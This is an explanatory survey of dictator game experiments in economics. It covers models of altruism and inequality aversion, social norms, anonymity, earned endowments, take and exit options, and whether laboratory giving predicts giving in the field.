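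"Giving According to GARP" first tests whether each person's choices were consistent. GARP, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, rules out choices that imply circular preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to A. Suppose Vera has 75 tokens, worth 20 cents each if she keeps them and 10 cents each if she gives them to the other person. She chooses $4.00 for herself and $5.50 for the other person, although she could have had $6.00 and $4.50. In another decision the values are reversed, and she chooses $6.00 for herself and $3.00 for the other person, although she could have had $4.00 and $7.00. Each option she turned down gives her the same amount as her choice in the other decision, and gives the other person more. No stable preference that values both people's money could lead to both choices.

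Only 18 of the 176 participants broke one of these consistency rules, and only three did so by more than a trivial amount. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, because 78% of simulated participants who chose at random broke the rules in the eight-decision version, and 95% did in the eleven-decision version.

Many participants also followed a simple rule exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to whichever rule their choices came closest to.

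| Type | Formula | Gift from $10 | Amount given up if the recipient gets double | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | *x* | nothing | nothing | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal payoffs | the smaller of *x* and *y* | $5 | $3.33 | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest total | *x* + *y* | any amount | $10 | 6.2% | 22.4% |

The "any amount" in the table matches the data. Eleven people always gave the tokens to whoever could redeem them for more. When the tokens were worth the same to both players, six of these eleven kept everything, three split evenly, one gave everything away, and one split $6 evenly but kept all of $10. In an ordinary dictator game, they would have fallen into at least three categories.

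For the 57% who followed no rule exactly, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible formula:

*u* = ((1 − *a*) · *x*^ρ + *a* · *y*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how readily a person trades equality for a larger total. According to *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), ρ = 1 means caring only about the weighted sum, and a very large negative ρ means caring only about whoever has less. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the one with logarithms.

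By these estimates, a typical person in the group closest to "equal payoffs" gives $3.84 of $10, and one in the group closest to "largest total" gives $2.83, so the first looks more generous. But if the recipient receives two dollars for every dollar given, the first gives $3.43 and the second $6.16. A single transfer therefore can't reliably rank even two people by how much they care about others.

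There are two reasons to be careful with the shares in the table. Andreoni and Miller recruited from intermediate and upper-level economics courses, so their participants may have included more selfish types than a group without economics training would. Each participant could also receive money from someone else's decision, and Engelmann and Strobel point out that a dictator who dislikes inequality but expects others to be selfish might therefore keep everything to make payoffs equal.

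*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* raises a further objection, which applies to estimates of ρ from later experiments of this kind. People who keep nearly everything at every price reveal hardly anything about how they would trade equality against the total payoff. The study instead asked MBA students to divide money between other people as impartial spectators.

Thirty-four of Andreoni and Miller's participants were also given fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose how many cents each token would be worth, from 0 to 10. Choosing less than 10 cents cost both players money, but eight people (23%) did so at least once, mostly when they had the smaller number of tokens. This choice looks like the envy in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and no version of altruism or warm glow would produce it.

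### Measuring which gifts people think appropriate

The formulas so far depend only on amounts of money. A dictator might instead follow a social norm, a shared understanding of what one ought to do. It is easy to explain any behavior by a norm after the fact, so Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, looked for a way to measure the norm separately, using people who never played the dictator game.

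Experimenters described the $10 dictator game to 107 people, who rated each possible gift on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters drew one possible action and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. The bonus gives people a reason to report what they think others consider appropriate rather than their own opinion. Economists call this kind of task a coordination game.

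With the ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, these were the averages:

| Gift from $10 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −0.80 | −0.64 | −0.44 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

People rate an even split as clearly proper, and giving more than half as less proper than giving half. These ratings don't seem to depend on who does the rating. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked dictators, recipients and uninvolved people separately and found stable norms across the three groups. People who have attended many experiments may still judge these choices differently.

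In the norm model, utility is the value of the money plus γ times the rating, where γ measures how much the person cares about behaving properly. Krupka and Weber used the choices of 106 other people who did play to estimate a weight of 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for the rating, so a person would give up about $5.66 to do something "very appropriate" instead of something "very inappropriate".

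With these average ratings, the norm model has the same weakness as the linear inequality model, because the best choice is always nothing or $5. Each of the first three dollars given improves the rating by about 0.2, and each of the next two by about 0.5, so a dictator who finds the first three worth giving will also find the next two worth giving. Krupka and Weber can still account for $3 gifts because they assume that people choose partly at random, taking better options more often. They estimate that a dictator gives $3 about one time in ten.

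The norm model does better when two games offer the same amounts of money but different actions. Krupka and Weber had some dictators play the standard game and others a version in which both players started with $5 and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both games allowed every split from $10–$0 to $0–$10. A dictator who cares only about the final amounts, whether out of altruism or inequality aversion, should choose the same split in either game.

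Raters judged taking more harshly than not giving. Leaving the recipient with $3 scored −0.16 when the dictator had given $3, and −0.38 when the dictator had taken $2. Since the even split kept its high rating, Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would choose it in the version with a take option. They also predicted that more of the remaining dictators would end up with the full $10, because the choices in between had become much less acceptable.

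Both predictions came true. Excluding the few dictators who gave more than half, 37% chose the even split when they could take, compared with 17% in the standard game. Among those who left the recipient with less than $5, 52% left nothing, compared with 40%. Each version had only about 50 dictators, mostly men from science and mathematics classes, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The ratings also can't show whether people follow the norm because they accept it or because they worry about how they look to others.

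### One $3 gift, four explanations

Four dictators each give $3 of $10.

Priya is an altruist in the economist's sense. Her utility is 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln *y*, and her best gift is $3.

Tom gets a warm glow from giving and does not care how much the recipient ends up with. His utility is 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln *g*, and his best gift is also $3.

Lena dislikes unequal payoffs, and dislikes them more as the gap widens. Her utility is the money she keeps minus a sixteenth of the square of the gap. Keeping all $10 gives her a utility of 3.75, an even split gives her 5, and a $3 gift gives her 6, the highest possible.

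Karim gives $3 because he follows a norm. He weighs money against social appropriateness as the average dictator in Krupka and Weber's study does, but he believes most people would call a $3 gift "somewhat appropriate", as 26% of the study's raters did. His utility is 5.21 from giving $3, 5.07 from keeping everything, and 4.90 from giving half.

No number of further $10 games would tell these four people apart. Two other games would.

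| | Standard $10 game | Both start with $10 and the recipient gets triple | Both start with $5 and the dictator may give or take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (altruism) | gives $3 | gives up $0.67 | takes $2 |
| Tom (warm glow) | gives $3 | gives up $3 | gives $1.50 |
| Lena (inequality aversion) | gives $3 | gives nothing | takes $2 |
| Karim (norm) | gives $3 | depends on how people rate gifts in this game | leaves the even split |

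In the tripled game both players already have $10, so any gift would put Lena behind, and she gives nothing. Priya gives a little because the recipient gains three times what she loses, and Tom gives 30% of his money as always. In the last game Priya and Lena take $2 to get back to the $7–$3 split they prefer. Karim leaves the money alone because he thinks taking $2 is improper, even though he was comfortable giving $3.

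In an experiment with the tripled game that Cox published in 2004, 63% of dictators gave something, according to Engelmann and Strobel. Inequality aversion can't have been their only motive, because their gifts left them poorer than the recipient. Altruism, warm glow and a wish to enlarge the total all remain possible, although only 13% gave the whole $10, as someone who cared only about the total would have done.

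## How giving changes when the situation changes

Experimenters have tried to separate motives like those of Priya, Tom, Lena and Karim by changing one feature of the game at a time. They have varied who can see the choice, how the dictator got the money, what else the dictator may do with it, and whether the dictator can leave. Most of these changes reduce giving, some drastically.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

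Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, an early version of their 1994 article, suggested that dictators give partly because of what they imagine the experimenter wants or will think. Even assigning roles at random could encourage giving, because people often use lotteries to hand things out fairly, and a participant who feels fairly treated may want to treat the other person fairly too.

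Hoffman and colleagues tested whether dictators give because of other people's expectations by using an envelope procedure that hid each dictator's choice from everyone else. Two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, compared with only 21% in Forsythe and colleagues' paid $10 game. In the envelope version, 84% gave at most $1, and only four dictators gave $3 or more, including one who gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving in ordinary experiments is mainly a response to other people's expectations.

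The envelope sessions differed from ordinary ones in more than secrecy. Dictators handled real dollar bills, a participant acted as a paid monitor, and the instructions stated repeatedly that nobody would know what anyone had done. A dictator might reasonably have taken this as a hint that the researchers expected selfishness.

In 1996 Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared four versions of the procedure, as EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes. The first kept every precaution. The second dropped the monitor and the two envelopes that held only blank paper. In the third, the experimenter opened each envelope and saw what the dictator had left. In the fourth, dictators wrote their decision on a form and collected their money from the experimenter. Giving rose from each version to the next, as the team had predicted, but most of the differences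 between individual versions were not statistically significant.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith attributed the pattern to social distance, arguing that the less isolated dictators feel, the more they follow everyday habits of give and take, even though nobody in the game can repay them. Bohnet and Frey challenged this explanation in 1999 in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*. In experiments that Engelmann and Strobel summarize, they let dictators identify their recipients, who could also say something about themselves. The average transfer rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. The recipients could not identify the dictators, so no dictator could hope for a favor in return. People may care more about a person they can see. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999), in a reply with the same title, cited their own double-blind games, in which over 60%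 of dictators kept everything and nobody gave half.

Engelmann and Strobel put the effect of the Hoffman procedures at about half of all giving. But in *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos, who corrected Engel's standard errors, estimate from pooled data that a double-blind procedure changes the average transfer by 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The pooled data may show no effect, despite the large one in a single laboratory, because the regression compares studies that could also differ in ways nobody coded. Another possible reason is that the label "double-blind" covers procedures of very different strictness. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, describe an experiment in which Franzen and Pointner used two random devices to disguise each answer, so that even someone who saw it could not tell what the dictator had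 decided. Dictators were more selfish under this procedure than under an ordinary double-blind one.

A strict procedure might also make people doubt that the recipient exists, as Engelmann and Strobel mention. This would undermine Hoffman and colleagues' interpretation, since even an altruistic dictator has no reason to leave money for room B if they think it is empty. The envelope procedure clearly lowered giving in their experiments, but we can't tell from the results how much of the drop came from secrecy.

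### Money the dictator has earned

Hoffman had also studied how earning an advantage changes bargaining. In a 1982 experiment with Spitzer, two people met face to face to divide $14. If they couldn't agree, one of them, picked at random, would get $12. All 12 pairs split the money evenly, so the people with the advantage accepted $7 when they could have had $12. In a 1985 experiment, players won the advantage in a game, and the instructions described it as earned. Only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly.

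In a dictator game, Hoffman and colleagues gave the dictator's role to participants who scored in the top half on a current-events quiz, and giving fell significantly. But the researchers told these participants that they had "earned the right" to the role, and acknowledged that this phrase could create a demand effect by leading them to think it was fine to keep the money.

Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, wanted to know why people still share when nobody can see them, as about 40% did in the 1996 experiment. They suspected that people shared because the experimenter had simply given them the money. They had dictators earn either $10 or $40, depending on how many quiz questions they answered correctly. Engelmann and Strobel report that when dictators had earned the money and decided under a double-blind procedure, 92% of those with $10 and 97% of those with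 $40 kept all of it, and nobody gave more than a fifth.

With secrecy alone, about two-thirds of Hoffman's dictators had kept everything. The comparison is between different laboratories, but it fits the drop of about 17 points that both versions of Engel's regression attribute to earned money. Formulas based only on final amounts can't explain the change. A recipient gets as much use from $3 whether the dictator won it in a quiz or found it in an envelope, so something else must have changed, most likely the dictator's sense of who has a right to the money.

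Donors to charities mostly give money they have earned, so the 97% who gave nothing do not show that people lack altruism when they spend their own money. Cherry and colleagues' dictators faced an anonymous person with no known need, and most people outside a laboratory would also give nothing to such a person. The result suggests that ordinary dictators treat the $10 as partly the recipient's, or at least as not fully their own.

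### Adding the chance to take

List recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and gave both players $5. Dictators got another $5 and could pass any of it to the recipient in steps of 50 cents. Other groups of dictators could also take money from the recipient, up to $1 in one group and up to $5 in another. In a final version, dictators could again take up to $5, but everyone had first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, for which future dictators earned $10 and recipients $5. A negative transfer in the table means that dictators took money.

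| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Mean transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0.00 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0.00 |

The drop from 71% to 35% is hard to explain if dictators care only about the final amounts. Someone who gives $1 in the first version prefers $9 for themselves and $6 for the recipient to $10 and $5. The new option, taking $1, leaves $11 and $4, which is even further in the direction they turned down. Adding it should make no difference to them, yet about half of the givers seem to have stopped giving. The first group had only 24 people, so the true share of givers in that version could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, but the difference between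 the groups is statistically significant.

List suggests that people infer which norm applies from the choices they are offered. In the standard game, an authority figure hands someone money and then asks whether they would like to share it, and giving nothing is the greediest option. When players can also take money from the other person, someone who gives nothing has passed up a greedier option and can feel they have behaved decently.

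The data also give a rough idea of how much taking bothers people. Nearly twice as many dictators took the full $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. Suppose taking any amount feels equally bad, and a dictator would pay $3 to avoid the feeling. That dictator would leave the recipient's money alone when the limit was $1, but would take $5 when allowed to.

After everyone had worked for their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything. Earning makes dictators less willing both to give away their own money and to take someone else's. Respect for property could explain both effects, and it is a moral motive even though it reduces giving.

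*Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (Bardsley, 2008) compared a game in which dictators could only give with one in which they could only take. In the version Engelmann and Strobel describe, dictators started with £10 and recipients with £5. When dictators could only give, about 55% gave something, so they apparently wanted the recipient to have more than £5. When other dictators could take up to £3, only about 15% left the £5 untouched.

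Engelmann and Strobel noticed that about 45% of dictators chose the most selfish option in each game, giving nothing in the giving game or taking the full £3 in the taking game. A further quarter in the giving game equalized the payoffs at £7.50 each, which was impossible in the taking game. The inconsistency therefore comes mainly from people who chose something in between. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that these people want to balance greed and generosity, and judge what is generous by the choices available.

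In a typical taking game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. In Flage's meta-analysis of 39 such experiments, with 7,262 decisions, dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% in ordinary games. The gap was larger when participants had earned the money. People are more reluctant to take money than to withhold it, as Krupka and Weber's ratings would suggest. List's experiment differs because it adds a take option to the ordinary game. Dictators may still be reluctant to take, but the new option also tempts them to do so and gives them an excuse to give less.

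In two preregistered experiments, Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez (2024, *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses*) found that people were more selfish when dividing a loss than when dividing an equivalent gain. Their explanation requires both a concern for how payoffs are distributed and moral rules, such as avoiding blame.

### The take option in the pooled data

Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of a take option. Zhang and Ortmann recoded the studies in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2013) and found that the option reduced giving by a large and statistically significant amount. They had warned in *A reproduction and replication of Engel's meta-study of dictator game experiments* (2012) that such results depend on how researchers define a feature and how consistently they code it.

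Grech and colleagues estimate the effect at −6.5 points, which is not statistically significant. Their variable records only whether dictators could take anything, not how much. In List's experiment, the chance to take $1 lowered the mean transfer by $1.00, and the chance to take $5 lowered it by $3.81. A variable that treats these two situations as the same can't give a good estimate of either effect. All of these estimates except Engel's have the same sign as the experimental results, but the experiments are better evidence of the effect's size.

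In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) note that giving is very sensitive to whether the dictator can also take money from the recipient, and they try to reduce this effect by making the game less abstract.

### Leaving without telling the recipient

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators decide how to divide $10, then unexpectedly offered them the option of leaving the game with $9. If they left, the recipient would never learn that there had been a game. Caviola and Faulmüller report that 28% of dictators left in one experiment and 43% in another. Some of those who left had just decided to split the money evenly.

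Leaving with $9 is not the best choice under any formula in the previous section that depends only on final amounts. A selfish dictator should stay and keep $10. A dictator who cares at all about the recipient, or who dislikes inequality, should stay, give $1, and still have $9.

Caviola and Faulmüller conclude that people give because the recipient expects it, and stop when the recipient expects nothing. That is plausible, but some dictators who want to keep the money may pay a dollar to leave because they care about the recipient's feelings. The recipient still gets no money, but is spared the news that someone gave them nothing. The surprise offer may also have suggested to some dictators that leaving was the sensible thing to do.

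In *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006) let dictators either play the game with $10 or skip it and collect the same $10, in which case the recipient would not hear about the game. This option halved the number of people who shared. They distinguish willing sharers, who want the opportunity to give, from reluctant sharers, who give if they have to decide but would rather avoid the situation. The remaining people never share. An ordinary dictator game doesn't distinguish a willing sharer from a reluctant one if both give $3.

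The amount people gave in the ordinary game poorly predicted whether they would leave when they could, since some of the most generous dictators also left. The option to leave affected sharing at every location, and it predicted how much people shared better than any demographic characteristic or their past donations to charity.

A second experiment was meant to make dictators want to give out of gratitude. The eventual recipient first had $2 and could share it with the eventual dictator. Dictators gave more to someone who had shared with them, but the chance to leave reduced their giving by about as much as in the first experiment.

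Varying the payment for playing the dictator game showed who was avoiding it. When playing paid more than skipping, more people played and the total given rose, but the average gift among players fell. The bonus mostly attracted people who kept everything and reluctant sharers who gave little. Those who had given the most when they couldn't skip the game came back only for a very high bonus. When playing paid less than skipping, few people played, but those who did gave a lot.

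Suppose that 60 out of 100 dictators would give something if they had to play. By Lazear and colleagues' estimate, about 30 of those 60 would rather not play. An experimenter who offers no exit would count all 60 as generous, while one who charges a dollar for entry would see a few very generous people. Both results describe the people who played, but neither measures how altruistic the 100 dictators are as a group.

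Other experiments support this pattern. Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson asked dictators for the smallest amount they would accept to leave the game, and about two-thirds named less than the full endowment. Outside the laboratory, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier found that many people who give to door-to-door fundraisers would rather have avoided the conversation and given nothing.

### Not knowing, and blaming chance

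Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered dictators a choice between $5 and $6 for themselves. One option would pay the recipient $5 and the other would pay $1, but the dictators didn't know which. They could find out at no cost, and the recipient would never know whether they had. According to Caviola and Faulmüller, about half took the $6 without finding out.

A dictator who cares even a little about the recipient's income has reason to ask what the recipient would get. The $6 option might also pay the recipient $5, and if it doesn't, the dictator can still take the $6. Some people may not have asked because they were indifferent or in a hurry. But a dictator who would have felt obliged to choose $5 for each player, had they known the payoffs, could avoid that obligation by not asking.

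*Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) had dictators divide $20, but with some probability a random draw would override their decision and give the recipient a fixed amount, either $0 or $1. The recipient saw the amount but could not tell whether the dictator or the draw had determined it, so dictators could hide their choice by giving that same amount. As an override became more likely, fewer dictators split the money evenly and more gave exactly the amount the draw would have imposed.

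The $1 gifts make sense if the dictators wanted to keep most of the $20 without anyone being able to tell that they chose to. Dictators who only wanted money could have kept all of it, and those who wanted to be fair could have given $10.

Andreoni and Bernheim attribute this behavior and the popularity of the even split to a concern for social image. People differ in how much they care about fairness, and want others to think they care a lot. A dictator who gives $9 out of $20 keeps an extra dollar but reveals that they are a little less fair-minded than someone who gives $10. For many people the extra dollar isn't worth that, so they join those who give exactly half.

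Dictators may also care about how they see themselves, since one who doesn't ask about the recipient's payoff is hiding it only from themselves. They can also care specifically about how the recipient sees them. Grech and colleagues estimate that dictators give 8 points less when they can choose to hide from the recipient what share they gave.

Caviola and Faulmüller go further and call the general pattern "moral hypocrisy", meaning that people pursue their own interest as long as they can still appear fair to others and to themselves. The experiments support this for many people, but far from all. More than half of the dictators in the $9 experiments stayed in the game, about half asked what the recipient would get, and half of the people who shared in Lazear and colleagues' ordinary game would still have shared when they could leave for free.

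### Turning down money that nobody else would get

Tjøtta (2016), in *You'll Never Walk Alone*, let economics students in Bergen choose between 450 and 250 Norwegian kroner, paid only to those picked in a draw. There was no recipient, and neither he nor the other students could learn who had chosen what. Of the 91 students, 28.6% chose the smaller sum, though he had expected everyone to take the larger one.

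Across seven experiments with 3,351 participants, about a third chose the smaller of two sums of money when there was no recipient. The amounts in the early experiments match a dictator game in which people could either keep 450 kroner and give 50, or keep 250 and give 250. In the first two experiments, 70.1% chose the even split as dictators, and 31.9% chose 250 kroner over 450 when there was no recipient. Some of those who split evenly may therefore have had reasons that had little to do with the recipient, but adding a recipient still more than doubled the share who gave up the 200 kroner.

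Only two people in the auditorium would receive money, so with 91 students, choosing 250 kroner instead of 450 cost each student about 4 kroner on average, well under a dollar. In a later experiment with higher odds, Tjøtta recruited 200 volunteers, promised to pay them, and asked them about the extra money only after they had finished another task. One person in each group of ten would win 500 kroner, and each participant decided how much of it to keep if they won. Of the participants, 64.5% chose to keep less than the full amount. On average, participants left 28.7% of the money, almost exactly the share that Engel's dictators give to another person.

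Tjøtta also asked people why they had chosen the smaller sum. Of 214 people in a national survey panel who gave an explanation, 42% mentioned a norm, for example that they had not taken part for the money or were not greedy. Another 26% thought the rest of the money could go to someone else, such as a charity or the poor. About 12% had misunderstood the question. Only 2.8% said the researchers would benefit.

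In four of the experiments, the same people also played a dictator game, and those who gave more as dictators tended to leave more money when they were alone. Tjøtta argues that the two choices should be unrelated if dictators give only because they care about how money is divided between themselves and the recipient. The argument holds for models such as Fehr and Schmidt's, which compare only the players in the game. But it doesn't rule out altruism more broadly, because someone who is generous to strangers may also tend to assume that leftover money will go to a good cause.

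Harrison and Johnson showed in 2006 that dictators think about where leftover money goes. In Harrison and Johnson's games, as Engelmann and Strobel describe them, the experimenter, another participant or a charity received any unclaimed part of the possible payout. Dictators gave less to another participant when a charity would get the leftovers. But the destination seemed to matter even when dictators' choices left nothing over, so concern about leftover money can't be the whole explanation.

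### The argument that giving is an artefact

Some researchers conclude from these experiments that giving is an artefact, meaning that the experiment itself produces the behavior it is supposed to measure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who cares about the recipient's welfare cares about how much money the recipient ends up with.
2. That person should therefore make matching choices in any two games that offer the same final amounts, and an extra option they don't want should not affect them.
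3. Many dictators break this rule. They stop giving when they can take, pay to leave, and avoid finding out what the recipient will get.
4. The experimenters changed the cues about what a decent person would do here, and left the value of money to the recipient as it was. So the cues explain the giving.
5. The standard game supplies unusually strong cues, since an experimenter hands someone money and offers them nothing to do with it except give some away.
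6. The transfer in the standard game therefore measures a response to those cues, and tells us little about altruism elsewhere.

Bardsley favors this interpretation but allows that people may really value outcomes and value them differently depending on the other options. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* extends the suspicion to research in small-scale societies. Dictators across cultures may be showing what they think they should do in a study of altruism.

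List is more cautious. He asks why students around the world send anonymous cash to strangers in laboratories when we rarely see anyone do it elsewhere. He still thinks his results confirm the importance of social preferences, "but not as currently modeled". He points out that people help an old lady across the street when the situation makes them feel responsible for her.

The main reply to the first two steps is that caring about someone need not mean caring only about their final payoff. Suppose Ana returns the extra $10 when a cashier gives her too much change, but wouldn't mail $10 to the same cashier. Either act would leave the cashier $10 better off. Few people would call Ana's honesty an illusion just because it depends on how she got the money. She cares about what she owes the cashier, which depends on the situation. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) call a person's own view of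 what is right in a given situation a personal norm, and argue that a preference for following such norms partly explains behavior in economic games.

Andreoni and Miller's participants chose consistently, but this supports the reply less than it seems to, because all their choices had the same form and the artefact argument is about what happens when the form changes. People responding to a cue could also choose very consistently.

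The changes across situations are also predictable, which is more impressive. Krupka and Weber's ratings predicted how a take option would change behavior, and they would have been useless for this if dictators were merely confused by an odd experiment. A skeptic can accept this result and still argue that following a norm is not altruism. In the economist's sense of altruism, the skeptic is right at least about people like Karim, who follow the norm regardless of how it affects the recipient.

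Step 4 claims too much. Cues explain why giving changes from one version to another, but they don't necessarily explain all of the giving. In List's experiment, 35% still gave when they could take $1. A third of Hoffman's dictators gave something with nobody watching, and half of Lazear and colleagues' sharers still shared when they could leave. Pressures that these experiments didn't remove may explain some of the remaining giving. A dictator behind a cardboard screen may still want to do what the study seems to be about, because secrecy hides the choice but not the purpose of the study. But showing that cues produce all of the giving would require an experiment without cues, and it is hard to imagine what that would look like.

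The effect of one feature also depends on the others. For example, guaranteed payment lowered giving in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' replication with £5 but not in their original £1 experiment. Researchers who remove one cue at a time may therefore get different results depending on what else they leave in place.

The reply doesn't fully answer the artefact argument. Even if concern for others is real and depends on the situation, researchers can't infer how altruistic a person is from a single transfer without knowing how that person understood the situation. Suppose two students care equally about strangers, but one thinks the experimenters are hoping for generosity and the other thinks they are studying how people handle money. The first may well give $5 and the second nothing.

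## Whether giving in the game predicts giving elsewhere

A take option or a quiz changes how much dictators give, but the people who give more than others in the game may also give more than others to charities and neighbors. If so, a researcher could still use the game to tell more generous people from less generous ones. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict the behavior they are meant to predict. An entrance exam has it if students with high marks later do well in their courses.

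Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, knowing someone's transfer doesn't help predict their behavior elsewhere, and at 1 it predicts that behavior perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation and a correlation of 0.5 for 25%.

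The average level of giving doesn't show whether the game predicts who gives more elsewhere. If everyone gave $2 more in a laboratory than outside it, the game would overstate generosity but still rank people perfectly. If half of a group gave in the game and half gave outside it, the rate of giving would be the same in both settings, even if the two halves were different people.

### Casino chips at a bus stop

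Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, compared people who knew they were in an experiment with people who didn't. According to *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, they chose Las Vegas because casino chips have value only there, so a visitor on the way home might plausibly give some away.

Two men working for the researchers staged a scene for a person waiting at a bus stop. One stepped aside to take a phone call. The other then hurried past, noticed $20 in chips in his pocket, said he was late for the airport, and offered the chips to the person waiting. According to beoutlines (2016), a blog that outlines research papers, there were three $5 chips and five $1 chips, so it was easy to share a small amount. With some people, the man in a hurry added that they could split the chips with the man on the phone. The man on the phone later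 walked back to the stop.

None of the 60 people in these two groups gave him any chips. If 5% of people would give in this situation, a sample of 60 would contain no givers only about one time in twenty, so the true proportion is probably below 5%.

People in a third group agreed to take part in a study. They received $20 in real chips and six fake ones. While the researcher's back was turned, they divided the real chips between an envelope marked "KEEP" and one marked "GIVE". The fake chips made the two envelopes feel alike. An assistant would later hand the "GIVE" envelope to a random person at a bus stop. Far more people shared in this group than in the other two.

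People may give in dictator games only because they know they are in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* leans toward this reading but warns that the evidence comes from one study of one population. However, the people who didn't know about the study could share only by approaching a stranger, explaining where the chips came from and offering him some, which the envelope group didn't have to do. Suppose a woman would put $3 in an envelope for a stranger but would pay $5 to avoid that conversation. She would keep all the chips at the bus stop and give $3 by envelope, though her concern for strangers is the same in both cases.

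The envelope group also had an explicit task of dividing money. At the bus stop, the man on the phone was only a bystander, even when the man in a hurry mentioned him. A closer match would have the man in a hurry offer the chips to both people and hand them to whoever stood nearer. But the person with the chips would then have to face someone who knew about them, which dictators in an anonymous game never do.

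The objection weakens the experiment as evidence that people lack altruism. It also makes the laboratory game a less reliable guide to how much people give in daily life, where generosity often involves some awkwardness or effort that the game removes.

### Envelopes in Tilburg

In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) made giving require the same money and effort from people who knew about the experiment and people who didn't. Each participant in the Dutch city of Tilburg received a stamped, transparent envelope addressed to a university volunteer. It contained two €5 notes and a card thanking the volunteer. To give the volunteer the money, participants had to mail the envelope or deliver it in person.

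Students received the envelope in a laboratory. Residents who had come to city hall to renew a passport or identity card either read the instructions in a laboratory or took them home. A fourth group, who knew nothing about the experiment, found the envelope in their mailbox, as if the mail carrier had made a mistake. Of the 40 people in each group, 23 students, 17 residents in the laboratory, 16 residents who decided at home, and 20 people who found the envelope in their mailbox returned it with money inside.

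These differences were not statistically significant. The two groups who decided at home differed mainly in whether they knew about the study, and the people who didn't know returned slightly more envelopes. But with 40 people in each group, their true return rate could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower to 32 points higher than the other group's. A second wave doubled each group to 80 people, and the return rates still did not differ significantly.

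Half of Stoop's unwitting participants passed along €10, while nobody in Las Vegas passed along a chip. The most likely reason is that keeping the envelope meant keeping a named person's money, whereas the man in a hurry had given away his chips. Stoop suggests that the volunteer's claim to the money may have mattered more than whether anyone was watching. Returning the envelope is more like returning extra change to a cashier than sharing a windfall, so his experiment doesn't settle what unwitting people would do in an ordinary dictator game.

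### The same people inside and outside the laboratory

Researchers have to observe the same people both in the game and outside it to find out whether the game ranks them correctly. The University of Zurich asks its students every semester whether they want to donate 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, matched these records with choices in classroom experiments. The students did not know the two would be compared.

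In one experiment, 99 students received 12 francs each and decided how much to give to the same two funds. The correlation between this amount and their average donation was 0.28 for the four semesters before the experiment and 0.40 for the four semesters after. Another 83 students received 18 francs each and could give to two Swiss charities, whose names they learned only later. For them, the correlations were 0.26 before and 0.25 after.

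Students who had never donated in the previous four semesters still gave about 8 of the 12 francs in class. This fits the idea that people are more generous in a classroom, but the real donation form let students give only all or nothing to each fund, and the average donation across all students was about the same in both settings.

Franzen and Pointner (2012), who report their own field experiment in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, object that the classroom task was so similar to the donation form that students may have guessed its purpose and tried to be consistent. This objection is weaker for the second experiment, which involved unrelated charities.

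Franzen and Pointner used an ordinary double-blind dictator game with another participant as the recipient. Four to five weeks later, 27 of their participants in Cologne found a letter in the mailbox that seemed to be misdirected. In it, a grandmother congratulated her grandchild on good grades and enclosed €10, the same amount as the endowment in the game. In Bern, the researchers waited two years and delivered letters containing 20 francs. They excluded two people who suspected an experiment, leaving 75.

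| | Returned the letter | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave something in the game | 53 | 21 |
| Gave nothing in the game | 14 | 14 |

Of those who had given something, 72% returned the letter, compared with 50% of those who had given nothing. The correlation between giving and returning the letter was 0.20 across both cities, 0.26 in Cologne and 0.16 in Bern. It was statistically significant for the combined sample (p = 0.04) and persisted when the researchers controlled for age, income and other characteristics.

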